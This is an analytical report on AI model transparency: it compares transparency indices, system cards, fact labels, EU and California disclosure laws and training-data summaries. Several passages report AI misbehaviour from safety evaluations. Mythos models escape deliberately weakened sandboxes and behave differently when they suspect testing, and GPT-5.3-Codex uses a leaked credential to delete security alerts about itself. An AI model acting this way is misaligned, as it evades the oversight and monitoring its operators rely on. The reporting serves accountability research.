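Most providers scored below 60%. Each of the 50 models could lose up to four points per topic, for a maximum of 200 across all models. The models lost the most points for their documentation on deception (148), compared with 124 for hallucinations and 116 for child safety.

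### xAI at the bottom and near the top

In December 2025, xAI came joint last in the FMTI with 14 out of 100. The same month, Mamirov and colleagues scored it at about 80%, among the leaders with Microsoft and Anthropic.

One reason for the gap is that the two schemes scored different things. The FMTI rates a company by its flagship model, which for xAI was Grok 3. xAI didn't submit a report, and the Future of Life Institute had found no model card for Grok 3 in July. The Atlas rates documents. Mamirov and colleagues don't list the models behind xAI's average, but the xAI document they reviewed was the Grok 4.1 model card, dated November 17, long after the FMTI team had gathered its evidence. Some of the gap may therefore reflect a real improvement in what xAI published.

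The schemes also measure different things. Wan and colleagues' percentages for each topic show that xAI earned four of its 14 points for information about the release, three for its rules on acceptable use, three for its rules on the model's behaviour and two for safeguards offered to customers. The other two were for publishing capability tests and naming its provider of computing power. It got nothing for training data or for the ten indicators on the model's risks and mitigations. The Grok 4.1 card concentrates on safety and misuse, which the Atlas weights heavily.

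A developer that fully documents everything on the Atlas's list except its training data, hardware, software and energy use would score 80% on the Atlas. If it also published nothing about who uses its model, how it monitors that use or how it governs itself, it would score at most 44 points on the FMTI. It would lose all 34 points for what goes into the model and another 22 for what happens after release.

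The choice of questions affects a transparency score far more than the weight given to each answer. A document with full marks for critical risk, safety evaluation and risk mitigations, and nothing else, would score 49% with the Atlas's weights and 42% (15 out of 36) if all 36 subsections counted equally. In the FMTI, only 15 of the 100 indicators cover roughly the same subjects.

Even so, xAI's 14 is well below 44, so the different questions can't explain the whole gap. The difference between Grok 3 and Grok 4.1 probably explains part of the rest, and lenient labelling by the language models may explain some too. Scoring the Grok 4.1 card with both sets of questions would help separate these causes. This is at least partly feasible, because *What Carries Forward?* (2026) applies 24 of the FMTI's indicators to the documentation of individual models.

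OpenAI's results vary in a similar way. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, scores models on 21 questions based on the documentation rules in the EU's AI Act. Its 39 models averaged 64%, and OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS models got 74%. OpenAI got 35% in the FMTI, which scored it on o3, a closed-weight model. Readers can't tell much from a transparency percentage unless they know which model and which questions it is based on.

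### Grading reports on dangerous capabilities

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades safety instead of transparency, but it has to rely mostly on what companies publish. The latest edition, from July, assesses nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas. Staff collect the evidence, including survey answers from five of the companies. Seven outside experts then award letter grades, though not every expert grades every area.

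Dangerous capabilities come under risk assessment, which has six indicators:

- whether the company tests for dangerous capabilities
- how openly it describes its elicitation
- whether it runs human uplift trials, which are controlled experiments on how much a model helps people cause harm
- whether outside experts review its safety evaluations
- whether outsiders can test the model before release
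- whether it pays people who find flaws

The experts give one grade for the whole area and decide for themselves how much each indicator matters. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind got a C+, Meta a D+ and xAI a D-, and the other four failed. Reviewers complained that no company had run human uplift trials for the flagship models under review, and that almost none had obtained a truly independent review. One found "gaping holes" in xAI's assessment, which had no data on whether its models could do AI research. xAI got an F overall. In the previous edition, also from December 2025, it had come fourth with a D, based on evidence that the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) collected before Grok 4.1 came out.

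An expert can notice a weak test in a long chapter, which a yes-or-no question about whether the results exist wouldn't reveal. But a single letter grade combines how well a company tests with how well it reports, so a company that tests carefully but publishes little could get the same D as one that tests badly and describes it fully. The institute acknowledges that it often can't tell poor transparency from poor practice and has to assume official reports are true. It also keeps each expert's grades confidential, so outsiders can't see how closely the experts agreed.

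### One disclosure under three schemes

Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude 4 reports more than ten evaluations related to biological weapons. The table scores this disclosure from 0 to 2 on each of four properties. The scores are judgement calls, but the reasons for them are recorded.

| Property | Score | Reason | Scheme that rewards it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presence | 2 | Anthropic published results for all these evaluations | All three |
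| Findability | 1 | The results are on pages 88 to 103 of a 122-page document | The Atlas, indirectly |
| Intelligibility | 1 | Anthropic compared the model with humans and other models, but printed no sample question and didn't say what would have changed its conclusion | The Future of Life Institute and, to some extent, the Atlas |
| Checkability | 0 | Anthropic didn't publish the code and prompts, and kept some questions private | The FMTI and the Future of Life Institute |

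In the FMTI, Anthropic got the point for publishing risk evaluations but not the one for making them reproducible. Neither result depended on whether the chapter started on page 3 or page 300. The Atlas rewards findability only in that its program must find the text, and the program can process page 88 as easily as page 1.

In its July 2025 evidence sheet, the institute credits the chapter with a "high level of detail" and notes the comparisons with humans, both of which help an expert interpret the results. The institute also rewards checkability through its indicators on independent review and outside testing, although an outside test can be as hard for the public to check as the developer's own. The FMTI's first two editions rewarded companies for describing their models' risks in a way a layperson could understand, but no indicator on the 2025 list appears to cover this.

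IBM's risk results, which Wan and colleagues quote, have nearly the opposite strengths. IBM lists seven scores between 0.81 and 0.87 on a test called ATTAQ, one for each type of harm, and notes that high scores are good. The list takes seconds to read, and outsiders have what they need to repeat the test. But the list includes no comparison score, so a reader can't tell whether 0.81 for leaking personal information is reassuring. The quoted scores are also for a Granite 3.0 model, while the FMTI lists IBM's flagship as Granite 3.3. IBM may have given the newer model's scores elsewhere in its report. IBM and Anthropic each got one point for publishing risk evaluations.

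### Do the scores reward volume?

None of the three schemes deducts points for a long or badly organised document. Adding pages can therefore raise a developer's score but should never lower it, so an index might encourage the documents that are hardest to use.

The Future of Life Institute's July 2025 sheet gives the length of each developer's main document, and for six companies it covers the same models as the FMTI.

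| Company and model | Length of main document | FMTI score |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude 4 | 122 pages | 46 |
| OpenAI, o3 | 31.5 pages | 35 |
| DeepSeek, R1 | 22 pages | 32 |
| Google, Gemini 2.5 | 17 pages | 41 |
| Meta, Llama 4 | 14.5 pages | 31 |
| xAI, Grok 3 | No card found | 14 |

Apart from Google, the companies rank in the same order by document length and by score. But six companies is a very small sample, and a developer that takes documentation seriously will probably both write more and answer more questions. The differences in score are also small compared with the differences in length. Anthropic's document was seven times as long as Google's and its score was only five points higher, although Google may have gained from writing its own report for the index.

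The FMTI's yes-or-no format rewards covering many subjects more than writing at length about any of them, because a company that has answered a question gains nothing from ten more pages on the same subject. The objection applies more to the other two schemes. The Atlas gives more credit for "detailed" than for "mentioned", and the institute placed Google DeepMind slightly behind its closest rivals partly because its model cards were less detailed.

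Mamirov and colleagues anticipate that providers might write to raise their scores. They respond that a section heading or a vague statement isn't enough for full credit, that three models judge the quality of the text, and that comparisons with other providers and over time would expose anyone who inflated a score. The first two points address empty text but not excessive text. The comparisons would help if one provider padded its documents, but not if all of them did.

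A better defence of these indices is that the presence of information is the only property people can score consistently. When the two researchers scored each company for the FMTI, they disagreed on 138 of the 1,300 scores. About 31% of their answers were yes (the final average minus the 9.7 points added later), and two people guessing yes at that rate would have disagreed on about 556. Similar agreement on whether a passage is clear seems unlikely, because readers with different backgrounds, such as a virologist and a purchasing manager, would rightly give different answers.

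The defence is right about clarity, but that doesn't justify checking only whether a developer has published a fact. An index can also cover things that make the fact easier to use, such as whether the summary names which version of the model the developer tested, whether the human score is next to the model's score, and whether the company has published its code and prompts. The FMTI already includes the last of these, and STREAM, the reporting standard for chemical and biological tests, includes many more. Two people could check such things about as consistently as they could check whether a company has disclosed its energy use.

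Such questions would also have to specify definitions. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) audits how Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI report on whether people can catch misbehaviour by reading a model's written reasoning. All three publish results on how much the written reasoning helps a monitor, but Anthropic defines and measures the concepts differently from the other two, so the results are hard to compare. An index that awarded a point just for publishing results would give one to all three companies.

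How easy a fact is to find can also be scored consistently, by timing people as they look for it, but the testing takes a lot of time. If ten readers each spent ten minutes on each of the FMTI's 1,300 combinations of company and question, they would need about 2,170 hours in total. Asking only five questions per company would reduce that to about 108 hours, less than three weeks' work for one person. A developer couldn't improve its search times by adding pages.

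## Shorter formats, legal templates and automated readers

Developers could cut those search times by publishing shorter documents, filling in a standard form, or letting readers ask an AI model their questions. Each option saves readers work but makes them depend on someone else's choices.

### Trading cards and fact labels

Campsie and colleagues collected their 22 documents, which total 476,000 words, to see whether the most useful parts of a model release would fit on something the size of a Pokémon card. The documents average about 21,600 words, so a 100-word card would keep about one word in 216.

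Short cards were mainly meant to make models easier to compare. Developers often run different tests, and when two of them report the same one, they may have used different versions, tools or settings. A card can show in seconds which model scored higher, so readers have less to find and read. But when space is short, details of the settings are cut first, and a small gap between two scores may come entirely from those settings. Readers have to trust that whoever made the card compared like with like.

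The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz wants the law to require a label for AI models. Perault's *AI Model Facts* proposes a short sheet that could list a model's knowledge cutoff, release date, supported languages and scores on standard benchmarks, the location of the company's headquarters, and links to its terms of service. The firm invests in AI start-ups, so it has a financial interest in light regulation, and Perault argues openly on the start-ups' behalf.

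Perault objects to broader requirements on two grounds. First, they would be harder on start-ups than on large companies, which can spread the cost of lawyers and compliance staff over a bigger business. Second, they may be unconstitutional. American courts mostly let the government compel commercial disclosures only if they are "purely factual and uncontroversial" and not unduly burdensome. A federal appeals court has already ruled against parts of two California laws, one on child-safety assessments and one on social media companies' moderation policies. Perault expects courts to reject a duty to speculate about a model's future risks for the same reason.

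The first objection is a good reason to exempt small companies, but not companies that already publish 200-page cards. The second is unsettled. *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* (Orr, 2026) reports that a federal court in California denied xAI's free-speech challenge to the state's training-data law in March, and that xAI is appealing. But that law requires companies to disclose what is in a dataset, so even a final win for the state wouldn't settle whether it can make them give opinions about risk.

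Perault's label has no safety results, and the "uncontroversial" standard would exclude most of the important ones. For example, Anthropic's move to "low rather than very low" is a judgement that people can dispute. A label for Fable 5.1 would therefore give the model's knowledge cutoff date but omit that its developer had become less certain the model was safe.

### Testing a card against a report

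*Impact Assessment Card* provides the best evidence that short formats help. The researchers, mostly from Nokia Bell Labs, designed a card that describes one use of AI and sets out its benefits, its risks and what reduces them, its data and models, and how to report a problem. Each participant then wrote two emails, each supporting or opposing an imaginary AI system, using a card for one email and a full report for the other. The systems were a supermarket checkout that recognises customers' faces and a car park camera that reads number plates.

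Two of the researchers graded the emails from 1 to 5 without knowing which document the writer had used.

| Group | Email grade with report | Email grade with card | Time with report | Time with card | Preferred the card |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI developers | 2.17 | 3.53 | 7 min 40 s | 6 min 5 s | 58% |
| Compliance experts | 2.31 | 3.59 | 9 min 55 s | 7 min 24 s | 58% |
| Members of the public | 1.91 | 2.92 | 6 min 34 s | 5 min 26 s | 70% |

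Members of the public wrote better emails with the card than either group of professionals did with the report. The improvement is large and appears in all three groups, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance.

It is less clear what the grades measure. The graders rewarded emails partly for covering risks and mitigations, and the card has a section on those, so a participant could score well by following the card section by section. Nobody could check whether the recommendations were right, because the systems didn't exist.

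The report also covered the same material as the card at greater length, so people who read only the card missed little. Anyone summarizing a 200-page system card has to leave out nearly everything, and the study can't show how readers cope with that. Some participants were wary even of this card. One developer called it "a little simple" and suspected that something was missing. The researchers also cite an experiment by Bracamonte and colleagues in which people found short model cards easier to understand than long ones but trusted the AI slightly less. Some distrust may be useful if it leads readers to follow the card's link to the full report.

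### One finding in one line

A card summarizing Anthropic's sandbox test of Mythos 5.2 might say "Broke out of its sandbox in 3.1% of tests." A reader could easily conclude that the model escapes about once in every 32 tasks. The line leaves out that Anthropic had deliberately weakened the sandbox, that a model could solve most of the scenarios only by escaping, and that the figure for Mythos 5 was 39%.

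A longer line, which would still fit on a trading card, can prevent that mistake: "Used outside files or credentials in 3.1% of 1,800 tests designed to encourage escape (Mythos 5: 39%)."

The card now makes the model look much improved, which may be too generous. Mythos 5.2 was more likely than other recent Claude models to suspect it was being tested, so some of the fall from 39% could reflect better behaviour only in tests. Adding that would take another line, and explaining how Anthropic measured the suspicion would take several more. Whoever writes the card has to decide which misunderstandings to prevent. A developer could accurately write that the new model escapes a twelfth as often as the old one, and a critic could accurately write that it still escapes.

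### Documents that software can read

Tagging attaches a code to each fact in a document so that software can extract it. Unlike a label, which is short because it leaves things out, tagging keeps the whole document. American companies tag their accounts in a format called XBRL. A figure for research spending carries codes for the item, the period and the currency, so a program can collect that figure from thousands of filings without anyone having to open them.

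AI documentation has a simple version of this already. Cards on Hugging Face can start with a block of tagged data, such as the licence and language, which the site uses in its search filters. Developers could tag test results too. For the virology score in the September Claude card, the tags might give:

- the name of the test, and whether a model has to pick one correct answer or all of them
- the snapshot of the model and whether its safeguards were on
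- the number of attempts
- the score, its margin of error and the human average

Anyone could then list every developer's virology scores and discard those from a different version of the test. They would also see at once, from an empty tag, that Anthropic hadn't said which version it used.

Tags suit numbers better than arguments. A tag could hold Anthropic's conclusion that Mythos 5.1 falls short of CB-2, but not the reasons for it. Readers also have to trust whoever did the tagging, because an error in a tag will spread to every program that uses it, and few people will check the tag against the original page.

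Tagging may also change what companies choose to publish. Blankespoor, who co-wrote the accounting review on processing costs, studied what happened when the SEC began requiring companies to tag the details in their footnotes. The rule made footnotes easier to process and didn't require any new information, but companies put more figures in them. Blankespoor compared these companies with similar ones that the rule didn't yet cover, so a general trend towards fuller footnotes probably doesn't explain the increase. Two other methods gave the same result. The increase was often larger where detailed information mattered more, and smaller at companies that were already highly visible.

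This result is encouraging and a little surprising. In the model by Hirshleifer and colleagues, companies disclose more when people are likely to overlook what they disclose, so making footnotes easier to read should have led them to disclose less. Perhaps investors reward companies for publishing usable figures, or notice missing figures more quickly.

AI developers might not react the same way. Auditors check company accounts, the law requires many of the footnotes, and investors can reward a company by bidding up its shares. A developer that voluntarily publishes its model's rate of misbehaviour has less to gain, and might stop once anyone could rank that rate against its rivals'. Blankespoor's result is also about the number of figures, which is weak evidence of how informative they were.

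### What the law makes developers publish

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. With each new model, they must publish basic facts such as its release date, languages and intended uses, a list similar to Perault's. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments and describe how far outside evaluators were involved. They must publish a safety framework as well.

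SB 53 doesn't prescribe a format, and a developer can comply by including the required information in a system card. The developer can redact trade secrets and anything that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years. Nobody has to check the document before publication. California's attorney general can sue for up to $1 million per violation, including for materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. That should deter lies, but a claim that a risk is "low rather than very low" would be hard to prove false.

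New York's RAISE Act is due to take effect on January 1, 2027, and follows California's law closely. It gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with California's usual 15 days, and sets up an oversight office in New York's Department of Financial Services.

Both laws require what the largest developers were mostly doing already, so they help most with a company that would otherwise publish nothing. Neither makes documents easier to find or read.

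California has a separate law on training data, in force since January 1, 2026. Orr explains that it requires a "high-level summary" covering twelve categories, and calls early compliance "broad and vague at best". OpenAI, for example, listed public internet sources, licensed datasets, synthetic data, and data from users and human labellers, but didn't tell copyright holders whether it had used their work.

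Under the EU's AI Act, developers give most of the required documentation to regulators or business customers in confidence, but they must publish a summary of the content used to train each general-purpose model. The Act supplies a form for this summary, a six-page Word document with sections on the model, its data sources and how the developer processed the data. Much of it requires only ranges and general descriptions, so a developer can protect its secrets without redacting anything.

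### Grading the training-data summaries

Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, turned the form into 242 questions. They scored each answer 0, 0.5 or 1, gave important questions more weight, and used the results to grade each summary on transparency and usefulness. Transparency covers whether the information is clear, complete, consistent and correct, and usefulness covers whether people can access and understand it. One person scored each summary, and a second reviewed the scores with them. The two recorded no disagreements, which is less reassuring than agreement between people scoring separately.

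A search in January 2026, more than five months after the duty to publish summaries took effect, found none from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI. (Models released before August 2, 2025, have until August 2027.) Summaries were hard to find because developers must publish them "in the same context" as the model, and each interprets this differently. The search turned up a web page on Hugging Face, a PDF on Google Drive and a Microsoft file called "data_summary_card.md".

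The Swiss AI Initiative's summary for its Apertus models scored highest, with 93% for transparency and 97% for usefulness. Microsoft's file for Phi-4 scored 33% and 25%. Microsoft answered a question about whether it had used public data to train the model by saying that it follows all relevant laws on personal information. Microsoft had not labelled the file as its legal summary, so the low scores may be for a document that wasn't intended as one.

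All six large developers have since published at least one summary. The AI Accountability Lab, the Dublin group that Blankvoort and Pandit belong to, runs a tracker called *GPAI Training Transparency*. At the start of December, the tracker listed 80 summaries, 64 of which the lab had graded.

| Developer and model | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Pleias, Baguettotron and Monad | A+ | A+ |
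| Swiss AI Initiative, Apertus | A | A+ |
| Google, Gemini 3 Pro | C+ | C |
| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | C+ | D+ |
| Mistral, Mistral Large 3 | C | C |
| xAI, Grok 4.5 | C | C |
| Anthropic, Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 | C | D+ |
| Meta, Muse Spark | C | D+ |
| DeepSeek, DeepSeek-V4 | D+ | D+ |
| Microsoft, Phi-4 | D | F |

The Lab also lists 46 models, 14 of them Google's, that it thinks need a summary but for which it has found none. The list includes four models from IBM and two from Writer, the two companies that scored highest in Stanford's transparency index. The tracker has no summary from either company. The Lab calls the list preliminary and may have missed some summaries, but if they are that hard to find, that is also a poor result for documents meant to inform the public.

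A good grade doesn't mean that a summary is true. The AI Accountability Lab's *GPT-5.5* (2026) gives OpenAI's summary for that model 87% for correctness, but the graders could not see the data. The summary lost points for things like inexact dates and a missing link to the official copy.

### Reading OpenAI's summary

OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) is seven pages long, and most people could read it in ten minutes. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, developers have to list the websites that supplied the most data. But a newspaper publisher checking whether OpenAI crawled its website would find no websites named where the form asks for them, only categories such as "legal and government resources" and "region-specific portals". The only dataset OpenAI names is Common Crawl, a huge public archive of web pages.

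The publisher has therefore found and read the document with almost no effort, but the answer is still withheld, and more time or expertise wouldn't reveal it. The ranges also limit what readers can learn. For text, OpenAI ticked "More than 10 trillion tokens", the top box, which has no upper limit.

Other answers are present but easy to misread. OpenAI ticked "No" when asked whether it had trained Astra on users' interactions with the model. In the next box, it says it may have used their interactions with products such as ChatGPT and Codex. The two answers are consistent, since hardly anyone could have used Astra before its release, but a reader who stopped at the first would probably think OpenAI had ruled out training on any user interactions. OpenAI also dates its crawled data from about March 2013, more than two years before the company was founded, and doesn't explain where the oldest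 material came from.

Orr argues that even a complete list would do little for accountability, because it wouldn't explain why a developer chose those sources. Nobody outside the companies knows how their crawlers decide which pages to collect, and research on other crawlers suggests that these choices can favour older, well-linked English-language sites. Orr's criticism is fair for somebody studying bias, but the newspaper publisher needs the list more than an explanation of how the developer chose the sources.

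### Enforcement so far

The European Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on August 2, 2026. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026) is dated July 30. The AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) counted 39 summaries on August 7, about half of December's total. The prospect of fines therefore seems to have led to more summaries in a few months than the legal duty alone had in a year, although new releases and more thorough searching probably account for some of the increase.

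The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that more than 30 companies had to explain how they comply with copyright rules. These companies hadn't published the form or hadn't answered informal questions. Separate requests to some developers of the most advanced models covered security and how much access they give outside evaluators.

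A company that ignores a formal request or gives misleading answers risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reports that the Commission was still reviewing the replies in October and that the requests don't establish any breach. The Commission appears not to have fined any company over them by early December.

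Enforcement is better at catching missing summaries than false ones. WilmerHale's *European Commission Releases Mandatory Template for Public Disclosure of AI Training Data* explains that the Commission won't audit the training content itself, but can act on complaints or on alerts from its scientific panel. A publisher would find it hard to complain that a summary omits its website unless it knew the developer had used the site. The developer's employees are more likely to know, and Mätzler reports that the AI Office now has a tool for whistleblowers.

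### AI models as readers

Readers can give the existing documents to an AI model without waiting for better ones. The Fable 5 card has 80,000 words, which would take a person five and a half hours to read. That is roughly 107,000 tokens, so a model could read the whole card for about 53 cents at an assumed price of $5 per million tokens. The model can also explain terms, which makes the card easier to understand, and readers can ask it about five companies' cards at once.

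The reliability of the answers is harder to judge. The AI agent that Wan and colleagues used for the Stanford index sometimes returned irrelevant passages, so two researchers still scored every company on every question.

That was in 2025, and models have improved a great deal since. But there seems to be no published test of how accurately they answer questions about system cards. Running one would take little work, because some hard questions already have known answers. For example, researchers could ask which version of Mythos 5.1 Anthropic tested for biological risk. A model could give the wrong answer while accurately quoting and citing the misleading sentence on page 15, and a user who checked the quotation would then be more confident in that answer.

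The test should also include questions that the card doesn't answer. If a model's answer is that a card has no confidence intervals for some evaluation, the user would have to read the whole card to be sure.

Small error rates add up over a long list of questions. If a model is right 95% of the time and its errors are independent, a buyer who asks 20 questions has only a 36% chance of getting 20 correct answers (0.95^20), and won't know which answers, if any, are wrong. For questions that matter, buyers are better off asking the model for every relevant passage instead of a single answer, and reading the passages themselves.

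### Cheap reading and expensive checking

AI readers do help with one kind of checking, comparing a developer's statements with each other. A model could read every card from the past year and list the conclusions that the published error ranges don't support and the claims that changed without explanation. Mowshowitz does this by hand, and few other people have the time.

Automated readers help much less when the evidence is outside the document. A model can find Anthropic's claim that Mythos 5.1 worked around controls in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions and explain what it means, but the evidence is in Anthropic's logs. Even when outsiders can rerun a test, somebody has to pay for the computing. Suppose a specialist who charges $100 an hour takes five and a half hours to read a card, then spends $5,500 rerunning one agent on MLE-Bench. A free AI reader would cut the total by 9%,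 from $6,050 to $5,500.

If disclosures become easier to read but not to verify, people will know about many more claims that nobody has checked. They may also forget more easily that the claims are unchecked, because a model can summarise true and false claims in the same confident prose.

### When the reader is the developer's own model

Mowshowitz used Claude Opus 4.8 to answer questions about the Fable 5 card after Fable 5 wouldn't discuss it. Anthropic built both models and wrote the card. Many customers will also use a developer's model to read that developer's disclosures without thinking about it, since the model they already pay for is the easiest to ask.

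A summary that is slightly too favorable to the developer is much harder to notice than a refusal, particularly when the bias comes from omitting bad findings. Someone who asks for the five most important findings in 319 pages can't tell from the answer whether it left out a worse one. This bias can be unintentional, because a model trained to describe its developer accurately and politely might also describe its developer's mistakes too politely. Developers can also make answers worse on purpose, as Anthropic originally planned to do for Fable 5 customers who were building rival models.

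None of this shows that Claude is biased about Anthropic or that GPT is biased about OpenAI. Researchers could test this by taking 50 unfavourable passages from several companies' cards, making a copy of each with the company name swapped, and asking each model to rate how serious the findings are. If Claude rated the same passage as less serious when it named Anthropic, that would be good evidence of bias. To test for omissions, they could swap the names in whole chapters and check which findings each model leaves out of its summary.

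Until somebody does this, a sensible precaution is to put important questions to models from two competing developers and read the original passage wherever their answers differ. Agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because both models may have stopped reading at page 15. Another option is an open-weight model, since the developer that published the card can't alter a copy running on somebody else's computer. But an independent model can still misread the card, so the reader would still want to know how often it answers such questions correctly.

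## Whether costly disclosure deserves to be called transparency

"Transparency" can mean releasing information, or it can mean letting outsiders see what is going on. A system card that hardly anyone can use is transparent in the first sense, but people disagree about whether it is transparent in the second.

### The case against

1. Transparency exists so that outsiders can judge what a developer is doing and respond to it.
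2. Most outsiders can't use the documents that developers publish.
3. So publishing these documents doesn't achieve transparency.

Anthropic's September 2026 Threat Intelligence Report illustrates the first premise. *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience* (Allison-Hope and Wallace, 2026) explains that the company describes threats it has disrupted, such as a system monitoring roughly 25 million SIM cards in Mali, so that governments, security teams and rival developers can stop similar ones. The report would have failed at this purpose if none of them could understand it, however much it contained.

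The best example for the second premise is Fable 5's originally invisible safeguard against building rival models, which Anthropic disclosed only in a very long model card. Forethought's *Notes on Inference Integrity* proposes that companies pledge not to make changes of this kind to a running model's behaviour without disclosing them, and that the disclosures be prominent, "not in a previously-unknown section of a model card".

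The philosopher Onora O'Neill (2002) argues in *Without Trust We Cannot Stand*, from her BBC Reith Lectures, that people who want to trust sensibly need to know what somebody is claiming, who is claiming it and how to check it. Publication may provide only the claim. It also removes secrecy, but O'Neill sees deception as the real enemy of trust, and deception can continue in public if readers face "a flood of unsorted information and misinformation". In *Accountability, trust and informed consent in medical practice and research*, O'Neill (2004) asks whether duties to be transparent are any more than duties to disclose, which overlook "the need for genuine communication".

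O'Neill recalls that Socrates published nothing because he didn't want his words to travel where nobody could question him about them. A system card has the same problem. Someone who reads page 15 of the September Claude card and wonders which version Anthropic tested can't ask. METR could ask follow-up questions because it interviewed Anthropic's staff.

But O'Neill wants institutions to account for themselves to people with "sufficient time and experience to assess the evidence and report on it", rather than expecting ordinary citizens to do the checking. She could therefore accept a document that only specialists can follow, as long as those specialists can question the developer and everyone else has good reason to trust the specialists.

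The law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider are more pessimistic. In *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* (2010), they review research on loans, medical consent, consumer contracts and other areas, and conclude that laws requiring disclosure regularly fail to improve people's decisions. Lawmakers have to choose the right information, companies have to present it well, and people have to read it, understand it and apply it. If each of those five steps worked 70% of the time, independently of the others, the whole process would work about 17% of the time.

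Even a good form can be overlooked when it arrives with many others. *The Failed Reign of Mandated Disclosure* (The Regulatory Review, 2015) describes an improved mortgage form that did well in laboratory tests. Outside the laboratory, borrowers receive it with at least 49 other forms, in a stack that can easily exceed a hundred pages. Each form that lawmakers add leaves borrowers less attention for the rest, and AI developers' system cards accumulate in the same way.

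Ben-Shahar and Schneider would abandon mandated disclosure, but their argument is about standard information that the law makes companies give inexperienced people facing a personal choice. System cards are partly voluntary, and researchers and regulators read them too. Ben-Shahar and Schneider also accept that simple information can work. Los Angeles County puts hygiene grades in restaurant windows, and these seem to have influenced customers and made restaurants cleaner.

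In *TMI?*, Bubb (2015) finds Ben-Shahar and Schneider's critique of mandated disclosure convincing for disclosures meant to help people deliberate, but not for those meant to influence quick, intuitive judgements. Bubb would test which disclosures work instead of opposing them all by default. That is sensible advice for AI, where nobody has yet observed how people use system cards.

### The case for

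1. A few capable readers are enough if they can pass on what they learn.
2. Outsiders can hold a published claim against its author later.
3. Writing a claim down disciplines the developer.
4. So publishing a difficult document can achieve much of what transparency is for.

*GPT-5.3 and Claude Opus 4.6*, a newsletter post, illustrates the first premise. Its author spent a weekend reading two system cards totalling 244 pages and retold the surprising parts in plain English. In one OpenAI security test, GPT-5.3-Codex set off an alert and learned that the defenders had caught it. It then found a leaked credential in the system logs, used it to enter the logging system, deleted the alerts about itself and finished the mission. The post also says that the Claude 4 card's account of the model reporting people to the authorities led to SnitchBench, an outside test of whether models do this, so that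 disclosure gave outsiders something they could investigate themselves.

Ben-Shahar and Schneider doubt that a few careful readers protect everyone else, partly because companies can treat those readers differently. Comcast, an American cable company, let customers opt out of compulsory arbitration if they notified it within 30 days. Careful readers could escape the clause, but it still bound everyone else. An AI developer could also give an attentive corporate customer a better contract. Fixing a dangerous flaw for that customer alone would be much harder, so this objection is weaker for the risks that matter most.

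They also argue that watchdogs can get information without a disclosure law, often by testing products themselves. Watchdogs can learn much about a model's behaviour this way, though testers may not know what to look for until a developer tells them. They can learn much less about mistakes in training, which may leave no trace that an outsider could recognise.

Google's late safety results for Gemini 2.5 Pro support the second premise. Critics could quote the company's promise to the Biden White House, reproduced in Transformer, to "publish reports for all new significant model public releases", but the promise was too vague about timing for them to prove a breach. Anthropic's "not yet by a factor of 2" was much more specific, so METR could show how much the statement left out.

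No public example clearly supports the third premise. The closest is Anthropic's decision to make Fable 5's safeguard visible, but a reader had already drawn attention to the safeguard, so writing the card may have had nothing to do with the change. Better evidence would be a draft showing that staff changed a plan because they couldn't defend it in writing. O'Neill warns of the opposite effect, that people "may massage the truth" when they know everything they write will be public.

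The cases for and against calling such disclosure transparency differ on whether outsiders must be able to judge the developer individually or only collectively. If every outsider must be able to do so personally, the case against succeeds. If it is enough that outsiders can do so collectively, the case for transparency is stronger, provided that capable readers exist and other people listen to them.

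### Two developers with the same mistake

Suppose two developers accidentally train their models on the answers to some of their safety tests, which inflates the models' scores. Developer A admits the mistake on page 212 of a 300-page report that is hard to understand, while Developer B publishes a clear 20-page report that leaves it out.

| Reader | Purpose | More useful document |
|---|---|---|
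| Small business | Choosing a model by Friday | B's, except that the safety scores will mislead it |
| Safety researcher | Deciding whether the scores are sound | A's |
| Rival developer | Avoiding the same mistake | A's |
| Regulator | Finding out after an accident what the developer knew | A's |
| Newspaper reader | Deciding whether to worry | A's, if somebody finds page 212 and a journalist reports it |

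A is more transparent about the mistake, and B is more transparent to most people about everything else. A is clearly better for letting outsiders hold the developer to account.

How much better A's disclosure is than B's depends on how many specialists read A's document. If each specialist has a 2% chance of noticing the admission, the chance that at least one notices it is 33% with 20 specialists working independently and 98% with 200. The real chances could be lower, because specialists may all skip the same dull chapter. For B the chance is zero, however many people read the 20 pages. B's readers also can't distinguish it from a developer that made no mistake.

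A still deserves criticism. Allison-Hope and Wallace cite a principle from formal company reporting, under which information is material if omitting, misstating or *obscuring* it could reasonably be expected to influence the main users' decisions. By that standard both developers did something wrong, though only A's readers can make up for it by working harder. A could have stated the mistake in one sentence of its summary, and the small business would have known by Friday.

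Asking everyone to write like B isn't a complete solution either. *Transparency is Surveillance* (2021), by the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen, develops O'Neill's argument and warns that experts who are made to explain their reasoning to non-experts may conceal their actual reasons and invent others for the public. A developer whose real argument needs 50 technical pages might publish a simpler one that didn't influence its decision. Readers would understand the simpler argument but wouldn't learn why the developer thought the model was safe.

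### A forecast that system cards will get worse

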